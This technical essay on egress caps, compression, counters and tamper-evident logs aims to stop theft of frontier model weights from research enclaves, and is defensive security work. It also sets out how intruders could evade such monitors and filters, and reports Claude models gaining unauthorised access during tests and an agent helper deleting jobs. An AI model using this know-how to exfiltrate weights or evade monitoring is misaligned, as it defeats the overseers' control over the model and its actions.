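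Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and they can bring in some of their own tools and tests. OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

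The terms that Transluce lists don't limit how many bytes its staff may take out, and the EconoTimes account of Anthropic's terms doesn't mention such a limit either. Both companies may have unpublished limits, and Anthropic's existing bandwidth controls presumably apply to METR's machines too. But the published rules govern what the evaluators may reveal, so a volume limit would be an addition to them.

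The evaluators' critics have not asked for larger exports either. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI's assessors have narrow access, cannot see the company's internal messages and can speak freely only with approved employees. An export cap would not affect any of these restrictions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside a company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls, and recommends that they publish detailed reports at least every three months. At 5 megabytes each, four reports a year would total 20 megabytes.

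### What fits under a small budget

The strictest cap worked out so far was 0.34 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a 2-trillion-parameter model would take two years, even if it were compressed to 1 bit per parameter. The cap would allow about 14 gigabytes over a six-week project like Transluce's, and about 41 gigabytes over four months, the length of Apollo Research's project.

Fourteen gigabytes can hold 140,000 agent runs of 50,000 tokens at 2 bytes per token, or at least 28,000 if the logs take five times as much space. Few evaluators would need to export more than that from the enclave. They could export every score and chart, the transcripts they quote and a large random sample for others to check. They would exceed 14 gigabytes only if they used wasteful log formats, exported full sets of token probabilities or relied on AI assistants that run outside the enclave.

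For interpretability, the same 14 gigabytes would hold the activations of about 4,300 tokens, roughly a seven-page document. Finished results, including probes, steering vectors, attribution graphs and charts, fit easily. The raw activations and the large autoencoders have to stay inside the environment.

Keeping a closed model's autoencoders inside the enclave limits researchers less than it may seem, because the autoencoders have nothing to read outside unless someone exports activations as well. The same is true of steering vectors, which need the model they were made for. Google DeepMind published its autoencoders because anyone can download the Gemma models and use the two together.

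The case for an exception is strongest for a modest sample of activations that would let outsiders check a result. A probe often needs only one list of activations per text, so 10,000 texts at one layer take up 330 megabytes, about a day's allowance. The sample of 150,000 lists would use a third of the six-week total. An operator could reasonably approve the smaller sample and ask why the larger one can't be analysed inside the environment.

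Exports of this kind allow only partial checks. Someone with the sample could retrain the probe but not test it on new text. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, according to EconoTimes. For closed models, it is better to let a second team into the enclave and keep the first team's files there for them.

That team will also need the exact settings, which take almost no space. The makers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, left out unusually large activations but did not specify the threshold, which would have taken only a few bytes to record. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore had to try three different values.

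An enclave for interpretability therefore needs a lot of internal storage and computing power. Recording one layer's activations for 8 billion tokens would take 262 terabytes, at a width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per number. Researchers also need to bring in their own software. An export cap doesn't restrict incoming data, but the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows only approved software. That rule would probably hinder a researcher who tries a new analysis script every hour more than an export limit of 0.34 gigabytes a day would.

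## Making honest exports smaller

An operator can't set an export cap below what researchers honestly need to send out, plus some room for busy days. If they need to export H bits a day and the cap is k times that amount, the minimum time for a theft becomes

Nq ÷ (ukH) days

Halving H therefore doubles the time a theft takes, as long as the operator lowers the cap to match. Suppose a team exports 0.7 gigabytes a day under a cap of 1.4. A thief who can use the whole cap needs 179 days to take a 250-gigabyte payload. If the team cuts its exports to 0.35 gigabytes a day and the operator halves the cap, the thief needs 357 days. The same compression doesn't help the thief, who has already made the weights as small as possible.

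### Keeping work inside

The largest reductions come from leaving data out of the export, for example by working in the intermediate data center that Greenblatt proposed in the Redwood Research post. Interpretability is the clearest case, since a recording of hundreds of terabytes may produce a probe of 33 kilobytes. Researchers who work there can't use their own machines or some of their usual tools, may have to wait for a free processor, and lose the raw data when their access ends.

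Evaluators can make a similar trade by exporting summaries. The transcripts of 10,000 agent runs take up about 1 gigabyte, but a score for each run and 200 transcripts picked at random take up about 20 megabytes. The random sample matters because a mistake in the scoring program doesn't show up in the scores. But researchers can only use a summary to answer questions they thought of before leaving. If a colleague later asks how often the model mentioned that it was being tested, someone has to go back into the environment and count. The operator can make this possible by keeping the raw files there after the project ends.

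Some programs generate several answers and keep the best. Greenblatt suggested sending out only the chosen answer and storing the others for later inspection. For research, the export should also include the number of rejected answers and their scores, which take up a few bytes. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the model succeeded once in two attempts or once in a hundred.

Exports could also leave out the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they act. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two open models as agents on five sets of tasks, including programming and data analysis. Reasoning made up 46% to 68% of the text generated by Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 29% to 41% of the text from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Leaving it out would shrink the models' own text by a factor of 1.4 to 3.1. A full transcript would shrink by less, because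 it also contains the files and command outputs that the agent read.

Cutting the reasoning from the exported file is better than switching it off during the run. Without reasoning, Gemma averaged 109 turns per task on one data-analysis test, up from 18, largely because it kept repeating failed edits. Transcripts of those runs would have been longer and would have recorded different behaviour.

Safety researchers often can't leave a model's reasoning out of their exports, because it may be the best evidence of why the model did something. They can read the reasoning inside the environment and export only the passages they intend to quote, but then outsiders have to trust their selection.

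### Coding text with a shared model

Most of what remains is text, which compresses well because much of it is predictable. A method called arithmetic coding exploits this by using a language model's probabilities for the next token to store likely tokens in very few bits. A token with probability p costs

−log₂ p bits

A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, and one it gave 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Without prediction, encoding one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

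The coder manages to use fractions of a bit by turning the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. It divides that range among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 leave a slice with a width of

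0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0045

Naming a number inside that slice takes 8 or 9 binary digits, compared with about 50 for three tokens stored without prediction. The recipient runs the same model, finds the token whose slice contains the number, adds that token to the text and repeats.

Both sides of the boundary need a copy of the model, so it can't be the secret one. Greenblatt proposed using a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, whose theft the developer could tolerate. The prompt came from outside, so the outside copy can also use it to predict the answer.

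Greenblatt's post includes a small experiment by Fabien Roger with Pythia, a family of open research models. Roger trained a larger Pythia model on a set of instructions and answers, then trained a smaller one on the larger model's answers. The smaller model's average prediction error on new answers gives the number of bits per token that arithmetic coding would need. This was below 1 bit, compared with 16 bits for a token stored in two bytes. Results improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt thought reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. The test was also fairly easy because the larger model always chose its most likely next token. Most services choose tokens with some randomness, which makes answers harder to predict.

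More recently, *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a coder based on a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, to the standard programs gzip and xz on ordinary text and code. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

| Method | Wikipedia text, bits per byte | Source code, bits per byte | Decoding speed on Wikipedia text |
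|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.98 | 1.72 | 199 MB a second |
| xz | 2.41 | 1.38 | 107 MB a second |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B with arithmetic coding | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.043 MB a second |

Files compressed with the language model are about 2.5 times smaller than those from xz, but decoding them is more than two thousand times slower. One H100 processor takes over six hours to decode a gigabyte of text. That is tolerable for a research team that exports a gigabyte every few days, but a public service that exports a terabyte a day would need about 270 H100s for decoding alone.

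### When the two copies disagree

Arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the model produce exactly the same probabilities, and two computers running the same weights often don't. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where 2,049 rounds to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then subtracting 2,048 gives 0, but subtracting 2,048 from 1 and then adding 2,048 gives 1. Different processors add up long lists of numbers in different orders, so their answers differ slightly.

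Suppose the slice for the word "yes" runs from 0 to 0.50001 on the sender's machine and from 0 to 0.49999 on the recipient's. If the coded number is 0.5, the sender means "yes", but the recipient decodes the next word in the list. The recipient's model then bases its predictions on the wrong word, so its later slices are wrong too, and the rest of the file decodes to nonsense.

Adler and Tang (2026) tested this in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, using two Apple laptops with different chips. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop and tried to decode them on the other. With plain arithmetic coding, no file decoded correctly.

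Their solution is to have both machines round each probability to the middle of one of a few wide bins. This can fail only when a probability is close to the edge of a bin, because the two machines might then choose different bins. The sender therefore adds a "helper bit" to tell the recipient when to use the edge itself. At the strongest setting, all the files decoded correctly, but the compression ratio for Wikipedia articles rose from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still less than half of gzip's 0.48.

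In *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead rounded the model's raw scores to three decimal places and calculated the probabilities on an ordinary processor. This added less than 0.002 bits per character. But two nearly equal scores on either side of a rounding boundary can still round differently, so rounding seems less safe than the helper bits.

A simpler option is for an enclave's operator to put identical machines on both sides of the boundary. Yan and colleagues wrote software that performs each calculation in a fixed order. When both sides used the same type of processor, it recovered every test file exactly. The operator should still keep the original until they have checked that the outside copy is identical, which requires only a 32-byte digital fingerprint of the file.

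### Adapters and shorter answers

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, measures how much further compression can go when the text comes from a chatbot. The researchers started with arithmetic coding based on Mistral 7B, an open model. They sorted a large collection of real chatbot conversations by topic and trained a separate adapter for each of ten topics to improve the model's predictions of text on that topic.

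Without an adapter, the compression ratio averaged 0.18. The right adapter lowered it to 0.09, and even an adapter for the wrong topic lowered it to 0.13. A program that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone reached 0.10, even though it picked the right topic only 55% of the time. The gain was largest for code and technical conversations, where the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10.

Adapters helped much less on Wikipedia text, where the ratio fell only from 0.176 to 0.148. The two kinds of text were about equally compressible without adapters, so the adapters probably learned phrasing that chatbots repeat and encyclopedia writers don't.

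The recipient also needs a copy of the adapter. If the operator trains it inside the environment on new transcripts, exporting a 100-megabyte adapter cancels out the space saved on roughly the first gigabyte of text. Training it outside, on transcripts that reviewers have already released, avoids that export.

Rinberg and colleagues then allowed the wording to change. They had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model, solve 90 AIME problems and rewrite each solution "as succinctly as possible". One rewrite lowered the compression ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered it to 0.034. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but the compressed size only halved, because most of the removed words were predictable and took up little space once compressed.

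Choosing the most compressible version hardly changed how often the final answer was right. This is only weak evidence about the quality of the explanation, because an explanation could lose a useful step and still end in the correct number.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The paper's most extreme method works like Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. If Haiku runs outside the enclave and Opus inside, only ten bits have to leave, one per answer. A full Opus answer to an AIME problem takes about 18,000 bits, so the compression ratio is about 0.0006. Haiku can send its questions into the enclave freely, or a second copy of Haiku inside can reproduce them.

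Rinberg and colleagues took problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, and counted how many Haiku solved after it received the ten answers. It solved 23% to 72% of them on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku might have improved just by checking its work, so they also ran a control in which it answered its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Solved when Haiku answered its own questions | Solved when Opus answered |
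|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

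Most of the improvement didn't depend on help from Opus. Across all 557 problems, its answers raised the share solved by only about two percentage points. The 72% figure comes from just 12 problems, and Haiku solved almost as many of those on its own. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so it hadn't pointed out any mistakes.

Even the two points may be an overestimate. According to the main text, Opus could see the correct answer, but according to an appendix, it used its own solution. In a variant where Opus definitely had only its own solution, and where the exchange could end early, the average recovery rate was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% with Haiku alone. These averages include problems that Opus had got wrong.

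Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little difference. Having Opus also write the questions helped more on two of the harder tests, raising the recovery rate to 51.5% on MBPP and 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. But the questions would then have to leave the enclave too, which would use far more than ten bits.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts the ratios into theft times for a provider that sends out one model's worth of text a day. A thief would need one day without compression, 5 days with arithmetic coding, 10 with adapters and 20 with succinct rewriting. According to the post, the question method would raise this to 250 days if it worked every time, but it isn't ready for real use. In the post's example of a secret 100-megabyte adapter, coding with topic adapters raises the theft time from 2.4 hours to only about a day.

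### What works for research exports

Lossless coding suits research transcripts because it preserves every word. An ordinary research team's 0.7 gigabytes a day, counted at 2 bytes per token, would take up about 1.4 gigabytes as plain text. At the rates Yan and colleagues measured, xz would reduce that to between 0.24 and 0.42 gigabytes, depending on how much of it was code, and the Qwen coder to between 0.10 and 0.15.

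The team would be close to the two-year cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day, or slightly over it, if it compressed with xz, while the language model would leave room for days with twice the usual traffic. Evaluators who export only scores and a sample of transcripts don't need either method, so the slower one is worth using mainly for teams that have to release full records.

Real research logs could compress better or worse than these test files. Some agent logs repeat text needlessly, and removing the repeats takes less compute than compressing them with a language model. Logs from studies that try to provoke strange behaviour contain more text that is hard to predict, such as the random-looking strings used in some attacks on models. The coder still reproduces those strings exactly, but they take up more space.

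The operator should compress the files, after any review, because a compressed file looks like random data to a human reader. If researchers submitted files they had already compressed, a reviewer would have to unpack each one to see what was in it.

Compression with a language model shrinks raw numbers much less than text. Armstrong and colleagues send data to an ordinary compressor when a quick test shrinks it by less than about 5%, because a language model could predict almost none of it. Activations are probably also hard to compress, since the last digits of each number look random. Rounding activations from 16 bits to 8 halves the file, and the researcher can check inside the enclave whether the rounded numbers still give the same result.

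Succinct rewriting is poorly suited to evidence. An evaluator who wants to show that a model misled a user needs the model's exact words, and a paraphrase might drop the hesitation or the false detail that mattered. The model under investigation might also be the one doing the rewriting, in which case it would be editing the record of its own behaviour. In the discussion below the post, Rinberg suggests testing a summary by having a model answer the same questions from the summary and from the original, but this only catches losses that the questions cover.

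The question method is even less suitable for evaluating the closed model, because Haiku writes the text that reaches the outside. It might help a researcher who works outside and wants occasional advice from the closed model, but its gain over the control is small, so there is little reason to build it yet.

None of these methods stops a dangerous answer from getting out. The post describes them as a way to protect the weights and says they don't prevent a user from making a dangerous request. At a ratio of 0.09, a 500-token set of instructions is less than 100 bytes. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that someone with access to the model could use the same methods to smuggle out more secret text per bit. If compression lets an operator cut the cap to a tenth, stealing the weights takes ten times as long, but about as many pages of compressed text can still get out each day.

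## Enforcing the cap and logging every export

The theft times calculated so far assume that the cap holds. An operator who sets a cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day still has to build a mechanism that blocks any data beyond that limit, even when an intruder controls the enclave's servers.

### One file on its way out

Suppose a researcher wants to export the sample of activations from 10,000 texts, a 330-megabyte file that uses about a day's allowance. She selects the file in her session and writes down what it is for. The system copies it into a staging area, where she can't change the copy, and computes its 32-byte fingerprint. A program checks that the file fits within the day's allowance, and a reviewer opens the staged copy and approves it. The file and the approval are recorded in the log. A release machine then sends the file down the outgoing cable, past a device that counts the bits, and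 the counter's reading is recorded in the log too.

The system should write the first log entry before it releases the file. If it crashes between the two steps, the operator has a record of a file that never left, which is much better than an unlogged export.

| Component under an intruder's control | What the intruder can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's session | Request exports in her name, or hide data in a file she meant to send | Review and the cap |
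| Staging area | Swap the file after the reviewer has approved it | The release machine, if it checks the approved fingerprint |
| Size check in software | Let through files that exceed the allowance | The cable's speed and the counter |
| Reviewer's computer | Show the reviewer a harmless file in place of the real one | The cap, and a later look at the logged copy on another machine |
| Release machine | Send anything, with no request or review | The cable's speed and the counter |
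| Egress log | Erase the record of an export | The counter's total, which no longer matches the log |
| Counter | Report too little | The cable's speed and any second counter |

Losing control of the release machine is the worst of these, because an intruder who controls it can skip every earlier step. After that, only the cable's speed limits how fast the intruder can steal data, unless somebody reads the counter and disconnects the cable.

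### Software settings and slow cables

The easiest way to impose a cap is to configure the network equipment. NVIDIA's manual for its network management software describes rate limits that an administrator writes into a policy file. The setting that points to this file defaults to "null", which turns the feature off. An intruder with administrator access could therefore raise the limits or disable the feature by editing a line of text.

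Mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, but the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. Automatic checks can catch some such errors. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives the example of a test confirming that two machines meant to be isolated from each other can't exchange traffic. An enclave's operator could likewise test the cap every week by trying to send more data than it allows to a test machine just outside the boundary.

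Software limits are still useful because an operator can change them in a minute and give each project its own allowance. But an operator who expects intruders on the servers also needs a limit that no command can change, and the simplest is a cable that cannot carry data faster than the cap. The table assumes the 250-gigabyte payload of a 2-trillion-parameter model stored at 1 bit per parameter. The serial speeds are old standard rates, and each byte is sent with two extra bits.

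| Outgoing link | Most it can carry in a day | Time to send the 330 MB file | Time to take the payload at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabit Ethernet | 10.8 TB | 3 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 10-megabit Ethernet | 108 GB | 4 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Serial line at 115.2 kilobits a second | 1.0 GB | 8 hours | 251 days |
| Serial line at 38.4 kilobits a second | 0.33 GB | 24 hours | 2.1 years |

The slowest line, roughly as fast as a home modem of the mid-1990s, enforces the two-year cap by itself. Software can make many serial ports run much faster, so a separate device with a fixed clock that the servers cannot reset has to set the speed.

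Such a line is inconvenient because the researcher waits a day for her file and any capacity left unused overnight is lost. A 10-megabit link with a counter that disconnects it after 0.34 gigabytes would deliver the same file in four minutes. But if the counter failed, the time needed to copy out the weights would drop from two years to 2.3 days. The faster link therefore seems reasonable only where staff would notice a broken counter within hours.

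### One-way links

Researchers need to bring in far more data than they take out, but with ordinary network software, importing data also uses up the outgoing allowance. The receiving computer confirms that packets have arrived, typically by sending one message of about 64 bytes for every two packets of 1,500 bytes. Importing 100 gigabytes this way sends out about 2 gigabytes of confirmations, six times the two-year cap. An intruder could also hide data in the confirmations.

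A one-way link, an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, solves this problem because nothing can travel back. The sender gets no confirmations, so it has to add extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. Greenblatt suggested one-way cables in his Redwood Research post but did not know how easy they would be to arrange. Companies already sell them as "data diodes". An enclave could have a fast data diode leading in and a slow one leading out.

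Besides the files themselves, the outgoing link also carries an address and other labels with every message. Greenblatt considered leaving these out of the count if attackers could not use them to send data, but thought guaranteeing this would be harder than counting every bit sent. He assumed a developer would write its own network protocol with very short labels.

### Why a simple counter deserves more trust

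A counter on the cable gives an intruder very little to attack, because it only has to add up bits and does not need to open the files or accept commands over the network. A server runs millions of lines of code and accepts commands from many people and programs, and a flaw in that code or any one of those users or programs may give an intruder a way in. Anyone can test the counter by sending 10 megabytes and reading the display.

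Greenblatt proposed using a physical splitter to divide the light in the outgoing fibre, so that several separate monitors each receive a copy. He would keep the monitors off the internet and attach a display for staff to read. Some monitors could be made with entirely different manufacturing processes, in case a supplier had built a hidden weakness into the usual chips. Because counting the outgoing data is simple, he thought a developer might build redundant counters from scratch.

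Using different suppliers can make the counters much less likely to fail together. Suppose each of three counters has a 1% chance of containing a hidden weakness. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three fail together is about one in a million. If the weakness would come from a chip that all three share, the chance is 1%. Thiergart and colleagues apply this reasoning to encryption devices on cables between buildings, requiring at least two in series from different suppliers, and the same rule would suit counters.

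A counter that only receives a copy of the light in the outgoing cable cannot stop the traffic, and data keeps flowing if the counter loses power. The operator therefore needs a separate switch that disconnects the cable when any counter reaches the limit or stops reporting. A false alarm from a broken counter would delay the day's exports, which is a minor inconvenience in a research enclave.

The counter is also too simple to distinguish a chart from a piece of the model. It can show that 300 megabytes left the environment on Tuesday, but someone has to check the log to find out what the data was.

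### What the log should hold

For each export, a useful log holds the complete file, its size and its fingerprint. It also records the sender, project, stated purpose, reviewer, time of release, and the counter's readings before and after the export. If the operator compresses the file after review, the log needs the fingerprints of both versions.

To make later changes visible, the operator can chain the entries together by computing

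fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

where H is a standard function that turns any amount of data into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so do those of entry 41 and everything after it.

An intruder who controls the log server could alter entry 40 and then recompute all the later fingerprints. To make this detectable, the operator can send the latest fingerprint each day to someone outside, such as the researchers' own institution. Each fingerprint uses 32 bytes of the allowance, and anyone who later recomputes the chain can check that it still produces the same value. A one-way link into the log server also helps, because it lets the enclave's other machines add entries but not retrieve or rewrite old ones.

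The chain reveals changed entries but not exports that nobody logged. To find those, the operator can compare the log with the counter. Suppose the log lists 200 megabytes of files for one day, addresses and error correction account for another 8, and the counter shows 213. The operator would then need to explain the remaining 5 megabytes. The comparison is useful even if it is imperfect, because a thief who took 5 megabytes unnoticed every day would need 137 years to take the 250-gigabyte payload.

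### Looking back through old exports

The cap keeps the cost of storing every exported file low. At 0.34 gigabytes a day, a year of exports fills 124 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. A public service would need to store terabytes a day.

The log should keep a copy of each exported file because reviewers may learn later what they should have looked for. If someone discovers in June that a researcher has been hiding data in the last digits of numbers, the operator can search every export since January for the same trick and estimate how much of the model has leaked. This would be impossible if the log held only names and sizes. Thiergart and colleagues require similar rechecks of data entering the secure network. The organisation records which version of its detection software screened each item, so that it can screen the data again when the software improves. An export log could also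 record the software version.

Keeping original records lets a company review them later if its filters or logging fail. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors ran without the company's biological-weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nobody saw a gap in the records. But Anthropic had kept transcripts and ran a new filter over them. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the filter flagged 62 transcripts, in which the company found no evidence of concerning misuse.

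In another case that rud.is describes, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. The deletions alerted the staff. Copying a file causes no such disruption, so an unlogged theft might never be discovered.

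Both cases suggest that the log should not depend on the system it records. An enclave's release machine should be unable to send anything until the separate log server confirms that it has stored the file. Tampering remains a weakness, as Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges when it says that the company's training logs allow later investigation "absent tampering".

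The operator of a research enclave should also keep its exports for at least as long as the model is worth stealing. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, but 30 days would cover only 4% of a two-year theft. The operator has to protect the archive too, because it would contain every piece of the weights that a thief had managed to send.

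### What developers have put in place

Anthropic has described an egress cap in more detail than any other developer. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these bandwidth controls first among the company's new security measures and calls them more unusual and experimental than the rest, many of which follow established practice. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

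Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the system. It did not present them as that low already. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic also said the work had forced it to learn how data flows out of its internal systems, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. An enclave's operator would probably get the same benefit, since setting a sensible cap requires first finding out what data leaves.

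Other controls support the cap. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses around them. Any bypass that lets one machine send data around the cap would weaken the cap for the entire model.

The later risk reports add little. The February and April 2026 reports use the same sentence, saying that the controls make theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The April report adds that Mythos Preview occasionally receives fairly sensitive internal access, which raises the risk of exposing data. The August report still lists egress limits among ten main controls, according to rud.is, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which.

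None of these accounts gives a rate. Stealing a 4-terabyte model would take four days under a cap of 1 terabyte a day and eleven years under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. Anthropic has a reason to withhold the number, since an attacker could use it to plan a theft too slow to set off the alarm. But without the number, outsiders can't judge how much protection the cap provides. An independent assessor with access to the figure could make that judgment without publishing it.

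In 2025 Anthropic described bandwidth controls as a step toward networks with no outside connection, which it thought might eventually be necessary. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, although it still planned to complete the first phase of that work. Its plans for logging have become more ambitious. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a plan to centralise the logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, and comments that the company is not close to achieving its full set of goals.

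OpenAI has published less about limits on volume. It listed egress restrictions among its safeguards in December 2025. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had rearranged its network boundaries so that an intruder who takes over one workload cannot use it alone to reach the internet or internal networks. This change makes it harder for an intruder to reach an outbound connection, but it does not limit how much data can leave through an approved one.

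### The physical limit in the SL5 draft

The draft standard for RAND's fifth level goes further. Its control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires organisations to limit the outgoing bandwidth of each Weight Enclave in hardware. The limit is meant to work "even if attempts go undetected", and the organisation sets it low enough that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long. Monitoring, traffic analysis and searches for hidden messages supplement the limit.

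Thiergart and colleagues state that this control depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where it is not, they require other controls. A research enclave would generally meet this condition, but a private adapter on a public model or a large public service would not. The draft leaves the actual bandwidth figures open.

It also suggests ways to send out less data. Most are familiar, such as removing the model's reasoning or combining results. A more unusual one is to have the protected model write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the Weight Enclave then carry out. A plan of a few pages could replace many gigabytes of code, files and command outputs.

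In the draft, data that passes a Weight Enclave's cap is still inside an isolated network, unlike data that leaves a visitors' enclave. A visiting researcher's report would therefore have to cross a second boundary to reach the public, presumably on a physical medium that staff have checked.

Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The counter would not record 4 terabytes of weights carried out on a drive, so the operator needs a separate record of every drive, and two people must be present whenever one is moved. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive only while the key stays secret, and a typical key is 32 bytes, small enough to export under any cap. In the draft, protected hardware holds the processors' keys so that the host computer cannot read them, and the keys for drives need similar protection.

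### What the limit costs

The cap is hardest on developers who train one model across several buildings, because the machines have to exchange corrections to the weights, called gradients, throughout training. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, one full set of gradients at 16 bits each is 4 terabytes, which would take 4,000 days to send under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day.

A courier carrying drives could move 4 terabytes a day, an average of 370 megabits a second, but the delay between deliveries is a problem for training across sites. If a training step takes 30 seconds, machines that exchange drives once a day run 2,880 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges for reinforcement learning as a speculative possibility and concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rule. They have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance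 cables could be made safe enough to use instead.

Researchers who fine-tune a model within one building avoid this problem, but the cap limits where they can work. A remote desktop sends video of the screen, and at 2 megabits a second, eight hours of work would export 7.2 gigabytes, about twenty times the two-year cap. Researchers therefore have to come to the building or connect from outside through a text-only terminal, which sends far less data.

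Working on site is also inconvenient, because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the rooms where people can reach protected data. A researcher who wants a colleague's opinion on a strange result can't share her screen on a call, and would have to export a chart or bring the colleague in.

### Routes that bypass the counter

To close off the physical routes, Greenblatt proposed a data center with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Thick concrete would surround the rest of the building, with a metal cage inside to block radio signals. After training began, nothing would leave except staff, whom guards would search and scan. Staff would work in groups of five and watch the others in their group. He admitted that a scan could miss a storage device without metal in it, but thought forcing thieves to use such exotic equipment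 would still help.

Ordinary maintenance can take the whole model out of the enclave without adding to the counter. A backup system may copy the enclave's disks to another site every night over its own cable, and a technician may send a broken drive back to its manufacturer. The operator has to keep backups inside the boundary, or treat them as transfers of weights, and destroy failed drives on site.

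Screens can leak less data than drives, but a camera pointed at a screen could still record data faster than a slow cable would send it, which is a good reason to ban cameras. The timing of messages can leak much less data than a screen. The operator can prevent most of that leakage by releasing approved files at fixed hours and having a device outside the servers' control set the pace of each transfer.

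Someone who memorised a page of numbers every day would carry out perhaps a kilobyte a day, so stealing 250 gigabytes that way would take hundreds of thousands of years. But they could easily memorise a password, and a guard at the door couldn't find it by searching them.

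## Checking that an export is what it claims to be

An operator can ban cameras and destroy failed drives without hindering research, but the approved route for sending out results has to stay open. Someone could misuse that route to send out pieces of the weights in files that look like research results.

The operator can reduce the share of each export that could carry weights unnoticed. If that share falls to a tenth, a theft that would otherwise take two years under a cap of 0.34 gigabytes a day would take twenty, and honest researchers could still export as much as before.

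### Filters for unusual text

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed using a small language model to measure how predictable all data leaving a data center is, and blocking or flagging whatever doesn't look like natural language. Such a filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If it let out 100 megabytes of flagged data each day, a thief limited to that amount would need 20,000 days to take a 2-terabyte model.

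Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder to filter, and research data poses a similar problem. Legitimate activation files already look random to a language model, so the filter would flag all of them.

Exported text can look plausible and still be the wrong text. Rinberg and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on inference verification that a capable attacker can keep a message's predictability within the normal range. They propose a stricter check that works out what the model should have written and compares it with what left the environment.

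### Rerunning the model

A program picks each token by combining the model's probabilities with a random number. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again.

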